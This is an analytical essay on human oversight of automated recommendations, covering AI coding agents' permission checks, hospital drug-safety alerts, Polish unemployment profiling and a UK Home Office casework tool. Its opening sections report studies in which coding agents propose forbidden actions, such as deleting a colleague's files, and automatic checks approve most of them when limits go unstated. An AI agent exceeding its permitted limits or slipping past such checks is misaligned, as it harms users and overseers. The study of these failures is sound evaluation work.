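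Having a model handle some requests saves the person's attention for the most doubtful ones, but the person may still approve those. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participants. Those 10 included all seven actions that went beyond the instructions, and the participants approved 46 percent of those seven.

Automatic mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In its February study, Anthropic had called such stops "an important kind of oversight". Stopping to ask may be especially useful when the user has left something out, because the classifier lacks that information too.

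### Limits that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one task, the user asked an agent to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files. An agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic check approved it. When the researchers added the missing restriction to the request, the check blocked the same action.

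In all, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted limits. For 132 of them, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up mentioned the rule that made the action wrong. The researchers then had each product's check judge the same actions with and without a statement of the limits:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
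|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Without the limits, the checks did about as well as guessing. In three rounds on the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's check approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

These were questions of fact about what the user wanted, and the user could have answered them in a few words. But users might not have caught the mistakes in an ordinary permission prompt, which may show only a command and a job number. No people took part in the test. The stated limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike many real users' instructions.

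When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Asking once about the limits before the work starts might therefore prevent more mistakes than any number of permission prompts during it.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic argues that people can supervise an agent without approving every step. In its data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and it advises governments not to require human approval of every action.

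However, interruptions are weak evidence of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other safeguards, and found none. Interrupting also works only if the damage is slow or reversible, so it may not help when an agent deletes a database.

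Anthropic concedes that automatic checking is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Some of its customers also keep certain decisions for people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, reviews each comment that Claude drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set the automatic check not to approve emails or chat messages.

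Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is effective, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 such actions will include at least one false block.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

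OpenAI's Codex already works partly this way. It runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network, and needs approval only to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox covered 9,280, so only 720 would have prompted a person under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user about the other 3.

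That reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users. It also denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, so it doesn't approve everything. OpenAI checked for false refusals by running the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of them. But if the staff were approving prompts without considering them, some of those requests deserved refusal, and the test counted approving them as correct.

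OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many reviews of mundane actions to adjust the sandbox first. They can add a folder that the agent may write to, or allow one specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Each change spares the reviewer, whether a person or a program, a whole class of harmless requests.

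## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software in hospitals also interrupts people before an action goes ahead, but here the person proposes the action and the software checks it. When a doctor orders a drug and a warning appears, the doctor can cancel the order, change it or go ahead anyway, which counts as an override. A doctor who clicks through a warning without reading it is therefore approving their own order, unlike a developer who approves a machine's action by clicking through a permission prompt unread. Automation bias would make doctors follow warnings too readily, so it can't explain why they override most of them.

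### How the software checks an order

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes the alert system at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The software compares each order with the patient's health record, including current and past medicines. Its rules came with the system, and the hospitals' pharmacists adapted some of them.

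An interaction rule checks for two drugs that are harmful together. An allergy rule checks the drug against the patient's recorded allergies, and a dose rule compares the amount with a permitted range. Many hospitals also have rules that use blood tests to flag patients whose kidneys clear a drug too slowly for the usual dose. In Riyadh, 80 percent of alerts were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who prescribed a 9-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, as a combination of tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate alerts.

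Most of these alerts raise questions of fact, such as whether the patient is really allergic or still takes the other drug. The doctor often knows the answer when the record is out of date or incomplete.

### Warfarin and an antibiotic

Some alerts involve a true rule conflict. Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. But according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the combination is sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

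Suppose a patient who takes warfarin for a mechanical heart valve develops a serious lung infection, and the most effective antibiotic interacts with warfarin. The doctor has three rules: keep the patient on warfarin, treat the infection with the most effective drug, and don't combine the two. The doctor can follow any two of these rules but not all three. The doctor could use a weaker antibiotic, pause the warfarin and risk clots, or give both drugs with frequent blood tests. If another antibiotic worked equally well without interacting with warfarin, the rules wouldn't conflict.

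The software has a rule against the combination but no rule that this infection needs treatment, so it can't detect the conflict. It shows the same warning to a doctor who has weighed the risks as to one who forgot about the warfarin.

Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert can show whether they were resolving a conflict or answering a question of fact. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected such reasons from 23 studies. "No reasonable alternatives" and a benefit greater than the risk suggest that the doctor resolved a conflict, while an outdated medication list concerns a question of fact. The most common reasons were "will monitor", which could follow from either kind of question, and that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is a matter of fact.

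### How often doctors override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of the alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90 percent.

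Doctors at the Riyadh hospitals overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million alerts of all types from June 2015 to December 2017. The rate was 97.8 percent for outpatients and 93.6 percent for inpatients. An inpatient order set off more than three alerts on average.

These rates count only the clinician's first response, so they may understate an alert's effect. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report, describes a study of 487 alerts in which clinicians overrode 400 at first but changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Even if those 228 include all 87 drugs whose alerts weren't overridden, clinicians changed or stopped the other 141 after overriding the alerts, which is 35 percent of the overrides. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the alert.

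### How often the override is right

To find out how many overrides were mistakes, pharmacists or physicians go through patients' records and judge each override against written criteria. The studies that Poly and colleagues list give very different answers:

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
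| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's own summary gives somewhat different ranges, apparently because a few override rates slipped in among the appropriateness figures.)

Two hospital studies show that the override rate for severe drug-interaction alerts is a poor guide to whether the overrides were appropriate. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) found that clinicians overrode 87 percent of the alerts in the most severe group, and that reviewers judged only 0.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of "very severe" alerts, but pharmacists there recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of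 the overrides they reviewed.

Neither study reports a catch rate (here, the share of orders deserving a change that doctors changed when the alert appeared), but their figures limit how high it can be. The last column below assumes that doctors were right every time they accepted an alert, and that the overrides the pharmacists reviewed were typical:

| Per 1,000 severe alerts | Overrides | Overrides that reviewers faulted | Highest possible catch rate |
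|---|---|---|---|
| Edrees and colleagues | 870 | 866 | 13% |
| Teaching hospital | 882 | 28 | 81% |

Part of this gap comes from the method, because a pharmacist who recommends no change hasn't necessarily judged the override appropriate by a reviewer's criteria. The alerts also differed. Half of those at the teaching hospital concerned one pairing of two kinds of blood thinner, and many were false alarms.

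Clinicians overrode nearly 96 percent of the more than 16,000 alerts in Edrees and colleagues' full set. Reviewers judged 45.4 percent of those overrides appropriate and found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues judged 68.2 percent of 496 primary care overrides appropriate.

In Riyadh, two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 244 of them (79.5 percent) appropriate. They also found that 246 of the alerts had been triggered correctly under the system's rules, so at least 183 alerts were correctly triggered but appropriately overridden. The rules behind those alerts were too broad, and fixing software errors wouldn't have helped.

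The pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, although some types were much more common than others. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87 percent. But a hospital that relied on the overall figure would miss that only 62 percent of overrides were appropriate for known allergies and 43 percent for newly recorded ones.

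Experts' judgements have limits too. Reviewers work from the record afterwards, and the doctor may have learned something from the patient that nobody wrote down. In the study of 487 alerts, reviewers initially agreed on 78 percent of cases and then discussed the rest.

### Repeated alerts and workload

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians override so many alerts. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts and about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations.

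Researchers tested two explanations for why drug-safety alerts can fail. One was overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts, few of them useful, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other was desensitisation, in which any alert becomes less effective as people get used to it.

The results for reminders fit overload better. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. Each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10 percent drop in acceptance. The number of patients or visits had no measurable effect. Acceptance fell steadily for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

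Six reminders is a small number, and monthly averages can't show whether attention declines within a single sitting, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The study was also observational and adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but not for interruptions or time pressure, so the extra reminders may not have caused the whole drop.

Clinicians accepted under 1 percent of drug alerts, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Nearly a third of these alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had seen the same alert for the same patient within the year. After overriding an alert the first time, clinicians overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats.

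That figure is weak evidence of pure reflex, because clinicians were overriding more than 99 percent of all drug alerts. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together also has little reason to decide differently at the next refill. The software could store that decision and skip the alert until something relevant changed, such as the dose or a blood test result.

### Making the override harder

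A hospital can also try to get doctors' attention by making overrides inconvenient. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing this in August 2006 on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop". The stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs, according to Penn Medicine.

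The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the stop (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5 percent). At the lower rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 orders after the 194 alerts with the stop, so the stop prevented about 85 more.

The stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that using the ordinary procedure on the other patients would be unethical.

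That is one delayed treatment for about every 21 extra orders the stop prevented. Whether the stop was worth the delays depends on how many bleeds it prevented, which a count of orders can't show. The measure of success also counts every abandoned order as a good result, presumably including some that patients needed.

A complete hard stop would be a precedence rule under which the ban on the combination always overrides the need for treatment. The nearly hard stop left the choice to clinicians, who still re-entered 83 of the 194 orders within 10 minutes. The hospitals later had a pharmacist call the doctor whenever someone ordered both drugs, but about 300 patients a year still received them together.

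### Showing fewer alerts

A more common remedy is to remove weak alerts. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends showing interaction alerts only for severe risks and dropping duplicate alerts for medicines that patients take as needed.

In 2018 and 2019, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands switched, in random order, to software that showed only the drug interactions that matter most in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk drug combinations became 12 percent less frequent after statistical adjustment. But four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all.

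Newer systems use more information about the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, a machine-learning system that raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts. Some acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which didn't necessarily make the prescription safer. The evaluation also had no comparison group.

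Genetic tests can also narrow an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break those drugs down slowly. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. They overrode 60 percent of alerts when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, but only 37 of 949, or 4 percent, when the patient had not. So these clinicians weren't overriding alerts indiscriminately. They apparently took earlier use as evidence of safety, though the acceptance figures can't show whether they were right.

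Hospitals can also have a pharmacist filter alerts first, though the pharmacist still has to read all the incorrect ones. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, published in September 2026, takes this approach and cites an earlier system in which pharmacists' filtering raised the share of correct alerts from 20.1 to 71 percent.

Higher acceptance matters only if patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies covering many types of alerts. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those measuring patient outcomes reported a benefit. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. They included only interaction alerts and required a comparison group, which left eight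 studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The odds ratio for harm was 0.86, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to some harm.

### Using overrides to fix the rules

Override records can show which rules need work. At the teaching hospital, they showed that the software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not use patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. One pairing of blood thinners caused half the alerts, so a better rule for that pairing could remove up to half of them.

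An alert can also appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted staff to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared when physicians opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part, so the physicians could do little except dismiss it.

A high override rate alone is a poor reason to delete an alert. A hospital that deleted every alert doctors overrode more than 85 percent of the time would lose the severe alerts in both studies compared above, although reviewers faulted nearly all the overrides in one and very few in the other. The hospital needs to know why doctors overrode the alerts, and the reasons they enter are meant to show this.

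The reasons clinicians select for overriding alerts are often useless. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons on the menus at 10 US sites, with between 3 and 100 at each. Many were claims that the alert was inaccurate, which could help whoever maintains the rules. With others, the clinician deferred to another person, who often couldn't see the message.

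In Riyadh, doctors chose "physician approved override" for 43 percent of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for 38 percent, so about four fifths of the records don't show why the doctor went ahead. Doctors also chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it for at least 19,510 alerts of other kinds.

The doctors typed a reason in under 0.5 percent of cases, and 68 percent of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". An analyst can't tell from a nonsense entry whether the rule was too broad, the patient's record was wrong or the doctor never read the alert. An overly broad rule needs replacing and a wrong record needs correcting, but an unread alert might need to be kept and shown differently. Dropping the nonsense entries from the analysis doesn't solve this, because the doctors who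 typed them may be the ones who paid least attention.

Typed comments can be useful when clinicians write them sincerely. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a treatment reminder for patients with high blood pressure and kidney disease. The reminder appeared 1,243 times and received 98 comments. Some clinicians wrote that another doctor was responsible for the treatment, and others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. Designers could have the system send the reminder to the other doctor, or check the record for intolerance first.

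Software can also learn from the overrides. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* cites a study in which machine learning predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, so that a hospital could consider removing them. At a hospital like those in Riyadh, a program that always predicted an override would be about 95 percent accurate. Even a better predictor would recommend removing alerts that doctors wrongly ignore.

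For allergy alerts, a hospital can correct the patient's record instead of changing the alert rule. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken amoxicillin, a closely related drug, without a reaction, software could suggest downgrading the allergy. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, describes the decision to permit such changes as a question of governance as much as technology. A wrong change could leave the next doctor without an alert.

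## Caseworkers and algorithmic recommendations in Poland and the United Kingdom

Polish job centres and the British Home Office have both used software that recommends the next step in a person's case. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation, much as a developer answers a permission prompt. The software doesn't check for rule conflicts. Any conflict is usually between the recommendation and something the official knows about the person.

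Both organisations also made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one. Accepting the software's result was the quickest option for counsellors in Polish job centres, and in the early months they did so more than 99 percent of the time. Hospital doctors, by contrast, override most alerts, and overriding is often the quickest way for them to continue working.

### How Poland scored unemployed people

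From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres had to place unemployed people in one of three "assistance profiles". The labour ministry wanted about 340 local offices to use the same criteria when they shared out scarce help such as training and subsidies. It refused to publish the scoring rules until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, won a court case.

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the scoring worked. The questionnaire had 24 questions, and the software answered eight of them from the person's registration record, which held details such as age, sex and education. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers on a list that the unemployed person was not supposed to see. Each answer added between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ.

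Suppose a 52-year-old woman from a remote village has been out of work for three years. Her score might include these points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Left school after lower-secondary education or earlier | 8 |
| Out of work for at least two years | 6 |
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Lives in a village far from any jobs | 5 |
| Woman | 1 |
| Registered mainly to apply for social assistance | 5 |
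| Would not have registered if she already had health insurance | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | 4 |
| Wants work, apart from the income, because others expect it | 6 |
| Would take a minimum-wage job only on certain conditions | 1 |
| Total | 52 |

The counsellor then asks when she could start work, and she replies that she could start as soon as somebody else can look after her mother. If the counsellor ticks "immediately", she gets no more points. If the counsellor ticks "I'm not able to tell", she gets 8 more and has 60. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, so if all her other answers score zero, this one tick decides her profile. A man who gave the same answers would have 59 points and stay in the second. (The real formula also weighted two groups of questions before it applied the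 cut-offs, so this sum is a simplification.)

The profile determined what the job centre could offer. The shares below are from HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article published by a Berlin research institute:

| Profile | Points | Share of unemployed people | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | 2% | Mainly job offers, with training or a start-up subsidy in justified cases |
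| II | 23–59 | 65% | The widest range, including job offers, advice, training, apprenticeships, start-up subsidies and subsidised jobs |
| III | 60–155 | 33% | Two kinds of special programme, or services from outside contractors |

Few offices ran the special programmes or had contractors, so most people in profile III got no help. But they kept their free health insurance and no longer had to look for work. Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and that some people chose their answers to get into profile III so that the job centre would leave them alone.

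### How often staff changed the profile

The score produced only a recommendation, and the counsellor could choose a different profile but had to type a justification. The software also showed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change.

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases in the first six months, according to ministry data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report this figure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, alongside their interviews with job centre staff and unemployed people. Another figure for the scheme is below 4 percent, so the rate may have risen later.

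In the same data, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to overrule the software and had been willing to do it. If these counsellors had average caseloads, they still accepted almost 99 percent of its recommendations.

The counsellors had very little time to do anything else. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took three minutes to write would lengthen the average 2014 interview by more than half.

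### Why staff accepted results they distrusted

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 percent said that profiling did not help them direct support better. Automation bias may have played some part, but it does not explain well why counsellors accepted results from a tool they doubted.

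Research on why people rely too much on algorithmic recommendations had mostly looked at the limits of human thinking. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) used the Polish case to argue that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how well staff oversee a system.

The policy was contradictory from the start because the ministry left the final decision to counsellors but also wanted decisions to be more uniform, and every override made them less so. In *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article on the system, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Counsellors had to justify their decision only if they changed the recommendation, in a signed explanation that the ministry could inspect.

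Flaszyńska puts more weight on training. She thinks it didn't adequately explain that the tool was meant to help staff assess people, and that many staff treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. Some told clients that their profile ruled out a certain kind of help, although a counsellor had assigned that profile and could have changed it. Staff also had little training in interviewing difficult clients, so some just read out the questions.

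Accepting a profile III result could also make a counsellor's work easier. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that short, infrequent visits from people in profile III left more time "for these people who I can help". Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, so they had a financial reason to focus on the clients most likely to find work. Counsellors may therefore have accepted some profile III results as a deliberate choice about where to spend limited time, rather than rubber-stamping them.

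It is hard to say which cause mattered most, because they all operated at once. But offices used the tool differently even though they all had the same software and the same law. According to HIIG, many staff treated the computer's answer as final, some used it as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. AlgorithmWatch links these differences to each office's culture. If that is right, the screen's design can't be the whole explanation.

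### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. One question was what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the counsellor had to choose from a list of 22 answers. Homelessness was not on the list, so a homeless person's answer could create a true rule conflict, because the counsellor was also supposed to record what the person had said.

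The software could not detect this conflict, and counsellors dealt with it on their own. One would tick "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Another asked whether the person also had a problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Others made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. They overrode the computer, but they also moved the person to the profile with the least help.

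Counsellors also used their judgement in smaller ways. They explained confusing questions in their own words, and sometimes skipped a question when they thought they knew the answer. They had to decide whether somebody who would commute three hours a day for a good enough salary was "ready" to commute. The unemployed person couldn't correct a wrong tick without seeing the list, and had no right to appeal against the profile.

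Some of this was interpretation, and some was a way to get round the algorithm without openly correcting it. Managers could also get round it, because in exceptional cases the law let them give people in profile I some of the help meant for profile II. One manager encouraged staff to do this for motivated clients, who were likely to find work and so improve the office's results, and called it "picking raisins".

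The 0.58 percent override rate includes none of these practices. A counsellor who ticked "immediately" for the woman in the example, because she clearly wanted to work, would in effect have overruled the scoring but been counted as accepting its recommendation. The rate therefore understates how often staff used their own judgement. It also doesn't show whether counsellors adjusted the answers carefully or ticked them at random.

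### No agreed list of wrong profiles

The override rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate, which here is the share of wrong recommendations that counsellors changed. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that were wrong, the catch rate $c$ can't be higher than it would be if every change was a correction:

$$c \le \frac{0.0058}{p}$$

If 5 percent of the recommendations were wrong, counsellors caught at most about 12 percent of the errors, but if only 0.5 percent were wrong, they could have caught every one.

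Nobody knows $p$, and it may not have a true value. The law required help to suit the person's needs but didn't specify which needs belonged in which profile. The ministry adjusted the formula until it put roughly 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. In 2015 the ministry changed the targets to 15, 70 and 15 percent, so a person near a boundary could get a different profile even if nothing in their life had changed. The "right" profile for that person depended on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

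The algorithm was secret, and Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that outsiders struggle to assess the reliability of an algorithm they can't see. Job outcomes would not have shown whether it was reliable either. If somebody in profile III stayed unemployed, the score might have been right about their prospects, or the profile might have kept them out of work by cutting them off from training.

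The Polish data are good evidence that staff rarely overruled the software openly, and the interviews give believable reasons why. Neither can show how many people got the wrong profile because a counsellor failed to object.

### How profiling ended

The human review was a minor issue in the legal case that helped end the scheme. In 2016 Poland's human rights ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to examine the profiling rules, citing the constitution's protections for private life and personal data (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016). On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal ruled part of the scheme unconstitutional, mainly because the government had listed the data for profiling in a ministerial regulation, when parliament should have listed it in a statute.

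Parliament could have moved the list into a statute and kept the profiles, but by then the scheme had few defenders. The Supreme Audit Office had found that it could lead to discrimination, and 80.1 percent of job centres in the ministry's 2016 survey wanted the rules changed. An act of 26 April 2019 abolished profiling, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June.

The ministry kept a revised questionnaire, scored the same way as before, but made it optional for counsellors. When Flaszyńska surveyed the job centres in January 2020, all 317 that replied said they could still identify people who were far from finding work. One apparently still found it useful to sort people, and had introduced its own letters: A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. The main change was that a category no longer barred anyone from help.

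### The Home Office's recommendations

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help immigration enforcement staff choose which cases to work on and what to consider next. The Home Office's account of the tool appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator.

IPIC applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. The Home Office has withheld the details, but a rule might include people whose permission to stay has expired and exclude those with an appeal pending. The tool finds every record that fits, and managers can narrow the list to suit their priorities. It then returns the cases in order of priority, each with a recommended action. A member of staff accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate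 and rejects it if not. Staff must then enter any accepted action in the main casework system, because accepting the recommendation does not start the action.

The Home Office and the campaign group Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says that the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant somebody's application or bail, and only helps staff to prioritise. Privacy International says in *Automating the hostile environment* that training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens living in Britain. Both accounts could be partly right, since a tool can tell staff to consider deporting somebody without making the decision itself.

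The official's job will often be to check facts. Privacy International notes thousands of cases in which records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A business rule can work as intended and still recommend action against the wrong person, and the official may be the only one able to notice the mistake.

### More work to reject than to accept

Officials have to give a reason for rejecting an IPIC recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International learned this through freedom of information requests that took a year. It argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, particularly when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

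The explanation requirement is the more convincing part of this argument. Poland also required a written justification, and people there gave it as a reason for not changing profiles. The warfarin trial also showed that requiring extra effort can change what busy professionals do, though a short explanation in IPIC might have a much smaller effect than that trial's "nearly hard stop".

Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation can be useful. For example, the Home Office needs to know if they keep rejecting a rule's recommendations because the records are out of date. But an accepted recommendation may lead to somebody's detention or removal, so the case for recording a reason is at least as strong there. Accepting also creates work, since somebody then has to enter the action in the casework system, which may offset part of the imbalance.

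The different time limits could have opposite effects. An official who knows that a rejection is easy to reverse may feel safer rejecting. But an official who accepts too quickly has less time to correct that mistake, which is the more likely of the two to harm the person concerned.

The documents contain no measure of the effect, such as how often officials accept recommendations, how long they spend on each, or how many acceptances were wrong. The Home Office checks the tool every year by sampling data from a feature or a business rule. This can reveal a faulty rule, but not whether officials would have noticed the fault. A more useful test would be to require some randomly chosen teams to explain both acceptances and rejections, and see whether they reject more recommendations than other teams.

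### The complaint and the regulator

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The group says in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) that human review of both tools appears inadequate. It also objects that the Home Office did not tell people how IPIC used their data. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tools to process personal data, or at least to bring them into line with data-protection law, which restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

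The complaint about the tagging tool is in some ways stronger. Privacy International says reviewers can accept or reject the tool's recommendation but have no broader discretion. The tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag, apparently without meaningful human involvement. If so, nobody has to approve the score. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

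The Home Office had defended IPIC before the complaint. It said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The absence of those targets removes one possible incentive, but other targets, such as the number of cases a team must finish, could still push staff towards whichever answer takes less time.

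In a freedom of information ruling on 11 November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". The ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and it held that publishing them would probably help people evade immigration controls. It relied on the Home Office's statements and user guides, which describe what staff are supposed to do, and did not examine whether the tool complied with data-protection law.

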